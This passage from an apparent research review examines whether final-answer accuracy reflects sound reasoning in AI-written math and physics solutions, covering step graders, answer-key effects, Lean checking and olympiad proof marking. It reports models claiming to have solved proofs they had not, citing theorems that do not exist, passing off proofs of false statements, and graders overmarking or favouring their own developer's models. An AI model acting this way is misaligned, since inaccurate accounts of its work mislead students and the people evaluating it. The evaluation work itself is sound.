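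The label is final-answer accuracy again, applied to the continuations. It measures how easily a model can still reach the right answer from that point, and a model that is good at catching mistakes can do so from a false step. If each continuation recovers from the error with probability r, the chance that a false step gets a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − r)⁸.

When r is only 10%, the chance is 57%. Running more continuations raises it, to over 99% with 64 of them. The opposite error can happen with correct steps. If a problem is so hard that a model finishes it correctly only 5% of the time, all eight continuations from a correct step will fail about two times in three.

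Xie, Xu and colleagues compared hard labels from eight continuations with human labels. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. Larger models did not produce more accurate labels. Labels from a general model with 14 billion parameters were right 61% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model specialized for mathematics that was a tenth of its size.

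A grader trained on such labels can learn to accept false steps. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. A solution correctly factors it as 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. But 481 = 13 × 37, so the right answer is 3 + 37 = 40. The grader trained on automatic labels gave the false step 89 out of 100. A model that continued from that step could still have factored 481 correctly, which may be why similar steps had earned good labels in training.

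To fix this, the team has a second model read the continuations and discount any that reach the right answer by openly correcting the step being graded. In the cookie example, this would discount all five successes and reduce both labels to 0. If the second model detected only three of the five corrections, the soft label would fall to 0.25 but the hard label would stay at 1. Discounting these continuations raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. After further training in which the grader revised labels that differed greatly from its own scores, its score for the step about 481 fell to 36.

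### How good the graders are

A grader that calls every solution flawed will catch every error, so a fair score has to count clean solutions too. ProcessBench is a collection of model-written solutions to math problems in which experts labelled the first error. Its usual score combines a, the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the right step, with b, the share of clean solutions that it passes:

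F1 = 2ab/(a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is low whenever either one is low. A grader that found the error in every flawed solution but also flagged every clean one would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50. Xie, Xu and colleagues report that on solutions to GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found the faulty step in 70.0% of the flawed solutions and passed 91.2% of the clean ones, for an F1 of 79.2.

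These figures show the weakness of automatic labels. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model trained on them, passed 92% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but found the error in only 32% of the flawed ones. Its average F1 across the four parts of ProcessBench was 31.5, while another model of the same size scored 73.5 after its developers filtered the automatic labels. Problem difficulty also matters, as GPT-4o's F1 fell from 79.2 on school problems to 53.5 on olympiad problems.

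By late 2025, several open models that write long working before they answer could usually detect an error in a ProcessBench solution, but they were worse at identifying the exact step. Wu, Kong and colleagues reported F1 scores above 90 for detecting an error and about 80 for identifying the step. They calculate F1 differently, so these scores are not comparable with those above. On their own, harder test set, one of the best of these models, gpt-oss-120b, scored 75 for detecting an error and 64 for identifying the step. Their smaller grader, trained on the expert labels, scored 83 and 75.

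They also used their grader to check a public training set of 674,000 math solutions that other researchers had screened only by final answer. It flagged 8% of them, and experts agreed with 44 of the 50 flags they checked, which implies that about 7% of the solutions had errors in the working. The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out errors that the grader missed. In 19 of the 50, the model had changed the problem or added a condition. A student who checks only the algebra would have trouble spotting that kind of error.

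Outside mathematics, step-level graders can be much worse. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, had two physicians label 305 pieces of model-written reasoning about 40 real patients. Model graders that judged the pieces directly accepted between 59% and 96% of those the physicians had marked as problematic. The physicians were strict and counted hedged and partly true statements as problematic, but a grader that accepts 96% of problematic pieces is still of little use to a medical student.

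### An audit of 237 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues carefully audited recent models on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that are difficult even for current systems. They kept only questions that had a single exact answer and needed several steps of reasoning, then removed those that were ambiguous or badly posed, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, producing 237 solutions.

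Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, two models labelled all 237 and debated their labels. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final labels were:

| | No error in the working | Error in the working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

Final-answer accuracy is therefore 154/237, or 65%, and the sound-solution rate is 130/237, or 55%. About 16% of the right answers (24/154) came from solutions that contained an error. That is more than double the 7% in the training set above, but these problems are much harder. The 55% is slightly too high, because the annotators did not count a missing derivation as an error.

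Most of the 24 errors were minor. In eight solutions, the model later corrected the error or abandoned the line of thought that contained it. Seven more contained a false remark that the answer did not depend on, such as a wrong description of a wave's phase when the question asked only for its amplitude. In another seven, the error was in the calculation but could not change the result. For example, one model used a formula with a wrong factor of plus or minus 1, but the factor appeared twice and cancelled.

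Only two of the solutions had an error in the argument that supported the answer. One question was whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass.

This breakdown is good evidence that accuracy is an adequate proxy. If only those two solutions count as unsound, 1.3% of right answers come from flawed solutions, instead of 16%. For teaching, the right figure is probably somewhere in between. A student can safely read past an error that the model corrects a few lines later. But a false remark about the phase of a wave may be what the student remembers, even though it doesn't affect the answer.

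The labels are also uncertain. In a pilot, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Any two annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right, 86% of the time on whether the working contained an error, and 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when neighbouring steps counted as a match. In the main study, the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 right answers with errors in their working. Physicists can therefore reasonably disagree about the judgments behind the 16% figure, but hardly about those behind the 65%.

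Accuracy scores can also be wrong, however, because they depend on the answer key. Of the 99 questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. The team corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions it kept. With three solutions per question, grading with the original key could have produced the wrong result for up to 42 of the 237 solutions. The estimated error rate for GSM8K is far lower, which suggests that answer keys get less reliable as questions get harder, because fewer people can check them.

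### Giving the grader the answer key

The main purpose of the study was to test whether an answer key helps a model to check reasoning. Eight model graders read the 237 solutions, first without the key and then with it. The instructions described the key as known to be correct but warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. These are four of the graders' results without the key:

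| Grader | Flawed solutions flagged | Clean solutions passed | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.525 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.632 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.795 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.844 | 0.83 |

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the first two columns, so a grader that guesses scores 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which flagged nearly everything, scores much lower on the harmonic mean.

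A researcher who audits solutions with a single model grader could report very different rates of flawed reasoning depending on which model they choose. According to the final labels, 45% of the 237 solutions contained an error. Claude Fable 5, the best grader, flagged 35% of the solutions, while Kimi K3 flagged 23% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 95%.

With the key, the eight graders' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that contained errors but reached the right answer, the rate fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few solutions, that drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

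A grader can do well on this test without reading the working. Suppose it flags a solution exactly when the answer disagrees with the key. It catches all 83 solutions with wrong answers, misses all 24 that have errors but right answers, and never flags an error-free solution. Its balanced accuracy is (83/107 + 1)/2 = 0.888, well above the real graders' average. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a grader given the key can follow an argument.

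Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the graders a false key for 82 solutions with wrong answers. They replaced the true key with each solution's own wrong answer and changed nothing else. The graders flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. In 177 cases, a grader working without a key had identified the exact step where the first error occurred. With the false key, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases. Even Claude Fable 5, one of the best graders, flagged 83% of these solutions without a key and 19% with the false one.

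A false key also made graders report errors that weren't there. When the team supplied a wrong answer as the key for 50 error-free solutions, the rate of flags rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the working instead of reporting that the final answer did not match the key.

If a textbook misprinted an answer, a grader told that the key was correct might understandably trust it and tell a student who had done everything right that step 4 was wrong. The simplest precaution is to have the grader judge the working before it sees the key. When the team did this and then let the graders revise their verdicts, the graders correctly identified the first wrong step in 42% of the flawed solutions, compared with 38% when they had the key from the start and 26% without it.

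In a separate test, the graders saw one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, and average balanced accuracy fell to 0.614. Small error rates also add up across steps. A grader that wrongly flags 3% of good steps will flag about 31% of error-free twelve-step solutions.

### Circuit problems

In some subjects, the decisive step comes before any calculation. In *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83 problems from an undergraduate course at Georgia Tech, most of which included a circuit diagram. Some of them had already built a tutor for such a course, but instructors had to write its detailed reference solutions by hand. The researchers wanted a model to write the solutions instead.

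Gemini reached the right final answer on 66 of the 83 problems, or 80%. The team then looked for where each of the other 17 solutions went wrong. In 13 of them, the model misread the diagram by reversing the polarity of a voltage or current source, reversing the direction of a current, or connecting the parts wrongly. Five solutions had errors in the analysis itself, including one that also had a misread source.

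A misread diagram is a confusing error for a student. If the model reverses a battery in its first line, every later equation can be a correct analysis of the wrong circuit. A grader who reports the first wrong step would point to the diagram, which is the most useful comment. Under a score like that of Liu and colleagues, every later step that used the reversed battery would fail. Many teachers would instead give credit for the method. The same solution can therefore score near the bottom of the scale or near the top, depending on the scoring rule.

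To catch these errors, the team had Gemini recheck each source in a cropped image and then compared its answer with the output of ngspice, a circuit simulator. If the two differed, the system tried again and eventually referred the problem to a person. This raised the number of correct answers to 81 of 83. On 43 problems from a different textbook, accuracy rose from 58% to 84%.

The simulator is a strong check because it doesn't make algebra mistakes. But like an answer key, it checks only the final values, and it depends on Gemini's description of the circuit. In one of the 83 problems, Gemini misread the diagram, so the simulator ran the wrong circuit and its wrong answer matched Gemini's.

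### Steps that a computer can check

A stricter alternative is to translate each step into a formal language and have a program check a proof of it. Lean, a widely used system of this kind, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the stated assumptions, so the check doesn't depend on a grader's judgment.

The earlier example divided x² = 2x by x. In formal terms, the assumptions are that x is a real number and that x² = 2x, and the goal is x = 2. No proof exists, because x = 0 also satisfies the assumptions. If the problem states that x is positive, that becomes another assumption and the proof is easy. The writer therefore has to state the precondition in the formal version.

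*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step grading on a large scale. It turns reference solutions to 3,015 exercises from a well-known mathematical analysis textbook into 26,116 statements, about nine per exercise. For each statement, a model is given the facts available at that point in the solution and must write a proof that Lean accepts.

A model first rewrites each solution in a structured language close to ordinary mathematical prose. Software then makes the hidden assumptions explicit, and GPT-5.6 translates the results into Lean. Several models compare every Lean statement with the original step, and a person decides each case in which any of them flags a possible mistake. This checking is essential because Lean can verify a proof even if the statement it proves doesn't match the original step.

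The other difficulty is finding the proofs. On a sample of 280 statements, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 88% within eight attempts. Three smaller models built for formal proof proved 36% to 40%. The team has a verified proof of every statement, so even the best models failed to confirm about one true step in eight.

A model that can prove 88% of true steps will confirm every step of a correct nine-step solution only about a third of the time, if success on one step is independent of success on the others. This is a rough estimate, because hard steps tend to occur together and the sample was not typical of the whole set. *ProofGap* also contains no false steps, so it doesn't measure how well the method catches errors. An instructor who used the method to check a new solution would still have to work out whether an unproved step was false, badly translated or just too hard for the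 model.

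## Grading whole proofs, and whether the gap with accuracy is closing

Olympiads and university courses often ask for a proof of a stated result. An answer key can't be used to grade these proofs because the question already gives the conclusion, so someone has to read the argument and award points. In early 2025, models that did very well on final-answer contests failed most olympiad proofs. A year later the best model earned nearly full marks, which is the main evidence that the gap between accuracy and sound reasoning is closing.

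### Seven points for one proof

Olympiad graders give each proof from 0 to 7 points. In Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a high-school contest, contestants had to prove that for any positive integers k and d, every base-2n digit of nᵏ is greater than d if n is odd and large enough. For k = 3 and n = 5, the base is 10, and 5³ = 125 has the digits 1, 2 and 5. For k = 3 and n = 9, the base is 18, and 9³ = 729 has the digits 2, 4 and 9.

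The USAMO does not publish marking schemes, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote their own for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). The last column here shows each part of their scheme applied to the middle digit of 125.

| Part of the proof | Points | Applied to the 2 in 125 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a formula for each digit | 1 | 125 ÷ 10 rounds down to 12, which leaves 2 on division by 10 |
| Rearrange the formula into one that is easy to bound | 3 | Take the last two digits first, 25; then 25 ÷ 10 rounds down to 2 |
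| Show that the digit must be large | 2 | The 25 is a multiple of 5² and can't be 0, so the digit is at least 2 |
| Say how large n must be, and show that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1 | 5³ is less than 10³, so it has at most three digits |

The proof uses the assumption that n is odd in its third part. If n = 4, then 4³ = 64, which is 100 in base 8 and has two zeros. An odd n rules this out because nᵏ is then odd and can't be a multiple of the even number 2n. The argument shows that every digit is at least n ÷ 2ᵏ⁻¹, rounded down, so any odd n above 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1) is large enough.

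A proof that does all this but never shows that nᵏ has at most k digits gets 6 points. A solution that works out a few cases and claims that the pattern continues should get none. Petrov and colleagues often saw models do this. Two judges marked each solution independently, and they could give points for a valid approach that the scheme did not cover.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

Petrov and colleagues gave 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems, worth 42 points in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3 points, or 25%. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 30%, and seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the later MathArena report, gives a lower starting point of just under 5% for the best model released before the contest. The two accounts seem to differ on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released by then.

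Some of the same models were close to perfect when graded only on their final answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* gives the reported accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on the 2025 AIME as 99.5%, but the model earned only 19% of the points on the USAMO. Part of the difference is because USAMO problems are much harder than AIME problems.

The models also failed in ways that difficulty doesn't explain. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed success, with two attempts by o3 as the notable exceptions. In many proofs, the models called a crucial step trivial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find anywhere. Training on final answers also affected the models' answers. Problem 5 asks for all values of k with a certain property, and the model QwQ worked out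 that every even number has it but put only 2 in its answer box.

The results for the 2026 USAMO, from *Beyond Benchmarks*, look very different:

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | Average cost per problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | $1.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | $0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | $0.84 |
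| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | $3.16 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | $0.08 |

GPT-5.5 lost about 3 out of 168 points over four attempts at the exam. Results on other contests are similar. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, and other groups reproduced that score.

The two percentage columns come from different problems, and MathArena chose some of the final-answer problems for their difficulty, so subtracting one column from the other would be meaningless. Comparing models within each column is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 is 4 points behind GPT-5.4 on final answers but 48 points behind on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points behind on proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but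 a 48-point difference is hard to attribute to noise. Below the very top, final-answer accuracy was still a poor guide to proof-writing in 2026.

### Why the gap may be closing

The argument that the gap is closing depends on the highest scores in that table. Because a seven-point proof can't be guessed the way an AIME answer might be, a model that earns 98% of the points on USAMO proofs very probably has sound working for most of its correct answers on the easier AIME too. Final-answer accuracy would then be a good proxy for its reasoning, and would take much less work to grade than proofs.

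That is an inference from one kind of problem to another. In the physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues, people marked the working behind right answers from recent models and still found errors in 16% of cases, though mostly minor ones.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* offers a comparison that doesn't depend on human marking. It describes ProofGrid, a set of tasks in which models write, check and repair proofs in formal logic. A very simple task of this kind would be to derive "not p" from "p implies q" and "not q". The rules fit in a short prompt, and a program checks the proofs, forgiving small slips of notation. Here are three models' scores on one of the proof-writing tasks, beside their final-answer accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH:

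| Model | MATH answers | Logic proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The three models have nearly equal accuracy, but their proof scores differ by up to 59 points. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has roughly matching accuracy and proof scores, as the convergence argument predicts, yet it earned 25% on the 2025 USAMO. So a model can close the gap on easier proofs while it remains wide on harder ones. If that pattern holds generally, accuracy should become trustworthy first in school mathematics.

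A high proof score also doesn't guarantee that a model judges proof steps consistently. ProofGrid pairs tasks to test whether a model's judgments agree with each other. Even top models often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they rejected when they saw it on its own. A tutor with this flaw could mark a student's step wrong after using the same step in its own explanation.

MathArena also tests whether models will claim to prove false statements. For this test, BrokenArXiv, it takes a result from a recent research paper, alters it so that it contradicts the paper, and asks a model to try to prove it. A model gets full credit for pointing out that the statement is false or admitting that it can't prove it, partial credit for changing the statement without saying so, and none for claiming to prove it as altered. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus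 4.6 under 5%.

GPT-5.4 earned 95% on the USAMO, where every statement to prove is true, but usually failed on a test of false statements, which suggests that the two results don't reflect a single skill. This weakness matters in teaching because students often ask for help with things they wrongly believe. The test probably exaggerates it, because a plausible falsehood from a research paper is much harder to spot than a typical student's mistake, and the request to "try to prove it" encourages the model to attempt a proof.

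### University and research mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 272 problems at the upper-undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, scoring each from 0 to 1. The pass mark was 0.9, which allows for flaws in the writing but not for a gap in the logic. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86% of the problems and GPT-5 Pro on 77%.

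These averages hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed on every problem in ordinary differential equations, where a proof often follows a standard recipe. In combinatorics, where a proof may have to construct something new, Gemini passed on 73% of problems and Claude on 27%. In graph theory, Gemini passed on 89% and Claude on 16%. The samples are small (19 problems in graph theory, and perhaps as few as 11 in combinatorics), and newer models have replaced all five. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect record in differential equations would have been a poor guide for a lecturer in discrete mathematics.

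*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research mathematics problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. The systems, run in late May and early June 2026, were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call public models many times. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system solved a problem about random differential equations by a new route that impressed the referees. On one problem, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

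The failures include a research-level case of a right answer with bad reasoning. In one problem, a set of weights adds up to 1. A coin that lands heads with probability p is tossed for each weight, and the total is the sum of the weights whose coins land heads. The task is to find every p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. For example, p = 0.6 does not qualify, because with two weights of ½ the total reaches 0.6 only if both coins land heads, which happens with probability 0.36.

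The mathematicians who set the problem suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but their own proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted an argument for the whole range up to 1/3. The argument relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the papers it cited, and even a slightly weaker version of one of these lemmas would amount to a form of an open conjecture. Both referees rejected the solution, though it would have passed a check against an answer key listing the suspected range.

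Referees complained that many of the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". The model that Ding and colleagues rewarded for correct steps had learned to do something similar.

### Cheaper models

A school may not be able to afford the top model in the table. Step 3.5 Flash costs about a sixteenth as much per problem as GPT-5.5 and earned less than half the points on the USAMO. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest open model that MathArena tested, earned 61%. The gap between closed and open models was also larger on proofs than on final answers, so a school that compared them by accuracy would underestimate it.

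But cheap models are improving quickly. Step 3.5 Flash scored 45% on the 2026 USAMO, higher than any model Petrov and colleagues tested on the 2025 exam. *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that an open DeepSeek model, running inside a larger proof-writing program, scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. The official Putnam graders marked its answers, and the score would have put it among the top three human participants.

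The software company Cline reports that a DeepSeek model reached the gold-medal cutoff of 29 points out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for 12 cents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the anonymized proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The result therefore depends on how well models can mark proofs.

### Models as graders of proofs

Expert marking is slow, and Lauren Williams, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Models could do the marking instead, but early attempts went badly. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. One, o3-mini, gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges gave them 0.9.

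Another grader, o4-mini, was closer to the human marks but favoured models from its own developer, OpenAI. It gave the four OpenAI models an average of 8.5 points more than the human judges did, and the other seven models 2.8 points more. Good presentation may explain some of the difference, since the judges found the proofs by two of the OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-pro, unusually clear.

MathArena had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade proofs for the 2026 USAMO. Gemini drafted a rubric for each problem, and people had to rewrite most of them heavily. Gemini also put every proof into the same format, so that style would count for less. If the three marks for a proof were within two points, the lowest one counted, because model graders tend to be generous. Otherwise each model saw all three evaluations and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. Members of the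 team then reviewed every solution.

| Proofs by | Mark after human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark | Claude Opus 4.6's mark | GPT-5.4's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

Gemini overmarked its own proofs by 11 points but Claude's by 19, which doesn't suggest self-preference. Claude overmarked its own by 12 and Gemini's by 6. General leniency explains much of this overmarking, and weaker proofs leave more room for it. GPT-5.4 hardly overmarked anything, but its own proofs were so close to full marks that we can't tell from the table whether it favours itself.

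The human review behind these figures was not fully independent. Reviewers could read the panel's comments while they worked, and on the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, they assumed the panel had found every error. A third of the points therefore depend on how well models find mistakes. This is unlikely to explain a rise from 25% to 95%, but it makes the last few points uncertain.

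Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven model graders with their experts on the university proofs. Three of them show how misleading an overall pass rate can be. (The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.)

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
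| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts' partly because its mistakes cancel out. Out of 100 proofs, the experts would pass about 68. DeepSeek-V3 would fail 8 of those and pass 13 of the other 32, so it would pass about 72 in total. A researcher who wants an average score can mostly ignore these mistakes, but they matter a lot to a student who is told that a proof is fine, because about one in six of the proofs that DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.2 Pro passes is flawed.

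The graders' errors also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1, while DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 too low, probably because they penalized steps that an expert would take for granted. Unlike Petrov and colleagues, the team found almost no preference for models from the grader's own family after adjusting for proof quality.

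A proof that relies on theorems students haven't yet learned is of little use to them, so a rubric written for their course should help. The team tried one that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks barely changed, and their correlation with the experts' marks went from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had used the general rubric, so strictly enforcing the course rules should have lowered the correlation more. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly ignored the new rules, unless few of the proofs broke them.

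Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, controlled the errors themselves. They started from correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, picked a target mark at random and planted mistakes that should cost the right number of points. This produced 48 solutions, which two experts then marked independently. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

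kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the squared difference between two marks, so a difference of 3 points counts nine times as much as a difference of 1. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, none of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53.

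These models look much worse than MathArena's panel, and the type of proof may be one reason. An otherwise correct solution with a planted error arouses less suspicion than a confused attempt. MathArena also rewrote its rubrics by hand and took the lowest of three marks, which offsets leniency.

A better procedure can also improve a single model's grading. Ospanov and colleagues had a model defend each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge the defences over several rounds, concentrating on the most promising marks. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. But this method requires a reference solution, which a student with a new problem won't have.

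### What a computer-checked proof settles

Checking a proof in Lean eliminates the grader's leniency, so the remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the intended one. When models write Lean proofs of recent research results for MathArena, its software restores the original statement before checking, in case a model has replaced it with an easier one. The software also rejects extra axioms and checks that the model hasn't redefined familiar notation to change the statement's meaning.

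Models produced few proofs of hard results in this form when MathArena tested them in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 proved 17% of the 41 statements, although it answered 74% of the final-answer questions that MathArena drew from similar papers. A Lean proof at this level can take thousands of lines, so the low score partly reflects the work of formalizing.

A verified proof also isn't necessarily one that a person can learn from. All nine correct solutions to the geometry problem in the 2025 USAMO relied on brute-force algebra, and Lean would accept a formal version of any of them. A Lean proof of Problem 1 would establish that every odd n above 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1) works. It would include the assumption that n is odd, perhaps as one line among hundreds, but nothing would direct a student to that line or suggest trying n = 4 to see what goes wrong.

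## What a learner needs from an explanation

Two sound solutions to the same problem can differ a lot in how much they teach. In one short algebra problem, a rectangle's length is 3 metres more than twice its width, its perimeter is 36 metres, and the student must find the width. Here is a terse solution next to one for a beginner.

| Purpose of the step | Terse solution | Solution for a beginner |
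| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the unknown | – | Let w be the width in metres. |
| Describe the length | – | The length is 3 more than twice the width, so it is 2w + 3. |
| Turn the perimeter into an equation | 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36 | A rectangle has two widths and two lengths, so 2w + 2(2w + 3) = 36. |
| Get the w terms alone | 6w = 30 | Multiply out: 2w + 4w + 6 = 36. Add the w terms: 6w + 6 = 36. Subtract 6 from both sides: 6w = 30. |
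| Find w | w = 5 | Divide both sides by 6: w = 5. |
| Check | – | The length is 2 × 5 + 3 = 13, and 5 + 13 + 5 + 13 = 36. |

Both solutions are sound and give 5, so any final-answer benchmark would score them the same. But the first line of the terse solution combines the two hardest steps, translating a phrase about the length into 2w + 3 and turning a fact about rectangles into an equation, without explaining either. A student could follow all the algebra after that line and still not know how to start the next problem. The longer version, however, would teach nothing more to someone who has already solved fifty such problems, and they might skim past its most important line.

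### Worked examples, labels and self-explanation

The beginner's solution is a worked example. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) draws teaching principles from research on such examples. Cognitive load theory provides the usual account of why they help. It starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in working memory at once. A novice who tackles the rectangle problem alone has to keep the goal in mind while searching for a move toward it. That search uses up the attention they need to notice how problems of this type work.

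In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some algebra students study worked examples, each paired with a similar problem to solve, while others solved all the problems themselves. The students who studied examples did better afterwards. Later work found that layout matters too. If a learner has to look back and forth between a diagram and a separate block of text, matching the two takes effort, and studying the example may help no more than solving the problem unaided.

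The first column of the table also labels the purpose of each group of steps. In the 1990s, the psychologist Richard Catrambone studied such labels using examples in which several lines of arithmetic were used to find a total. Some students saw a label stating that purpose, and others saw only the arithmetic. The students who had seen the label adapted more easily when a new problem required them to find the total in a different way. For the same reason, a student who moves from a rectangle to a triangle can still follow "turn the perimeter into an equation", but can't use "two widths and two lengths".

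How much a student gains from a worked example also depends on what the student does with it. Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded physics students talking aloud as they studied worked examples, and reported in 1989 that the successful learners had spent longer on the examples and explained more of the steps to themselves. That could mean that better students explain more, so in a 1994 experiment the team asked some students to explain a biology text to themselves, line by line. Those students understood it better than others who read it twice. Most learners don't do this well without prompting, but prompts direct their effort to some parts of the material and away from others.

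Silke Schworm and Alexander Renkl found in 2002 that adding instructional explanations to solved examples led learners to do less explaining of their own. The beginner's solution might therefore teach more if it left part of the explanation to the student, for example by asking why the equation contains two lengths. Teachers can also gradually remove steps from one example to the next until the student is solving whole problems.

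Full worked examples eventually stop helping as learners gain knowledge. In 2000 and 2001, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues studied this with technical material, including relay circuits, and found that the advantage of worked examples disappeared and often reversed, which they call the expertise-reversal effect. This is probably because experienced learners spend attention on reading steps they could already produce. The effect may not apply everywhere. When Fleurie Nievelstein and colleagues gave law students worked examples of legal cases in 2013, both novices and advanced students benefited. The reversal probably does apply to school algebra, which is much closer to relay circuits than to legal argument.

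### Giving help and withholding it

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the general problem the assistance dilemma. If a tutor explains everything, the student may read without thinking and never practise the hard step. If the tutor withholds help, the student may spend twenty minutes stuck on 2w + 3 or settle on a wrong method. How much each choice hinders learning depends on what the student already knows.

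The dilemma is also central to an old argument between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* proposes settling it by measuring which level of help works best for a given goal and state of knowledge, and suggests that neither side is likely to be right. One difficulty is that progress during a lesson can be a misleading measure of learning. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, connect the dilemma to "desirable difficulties", conditions such as mixed practice that slow learning at first but often improve memory and transfer later.

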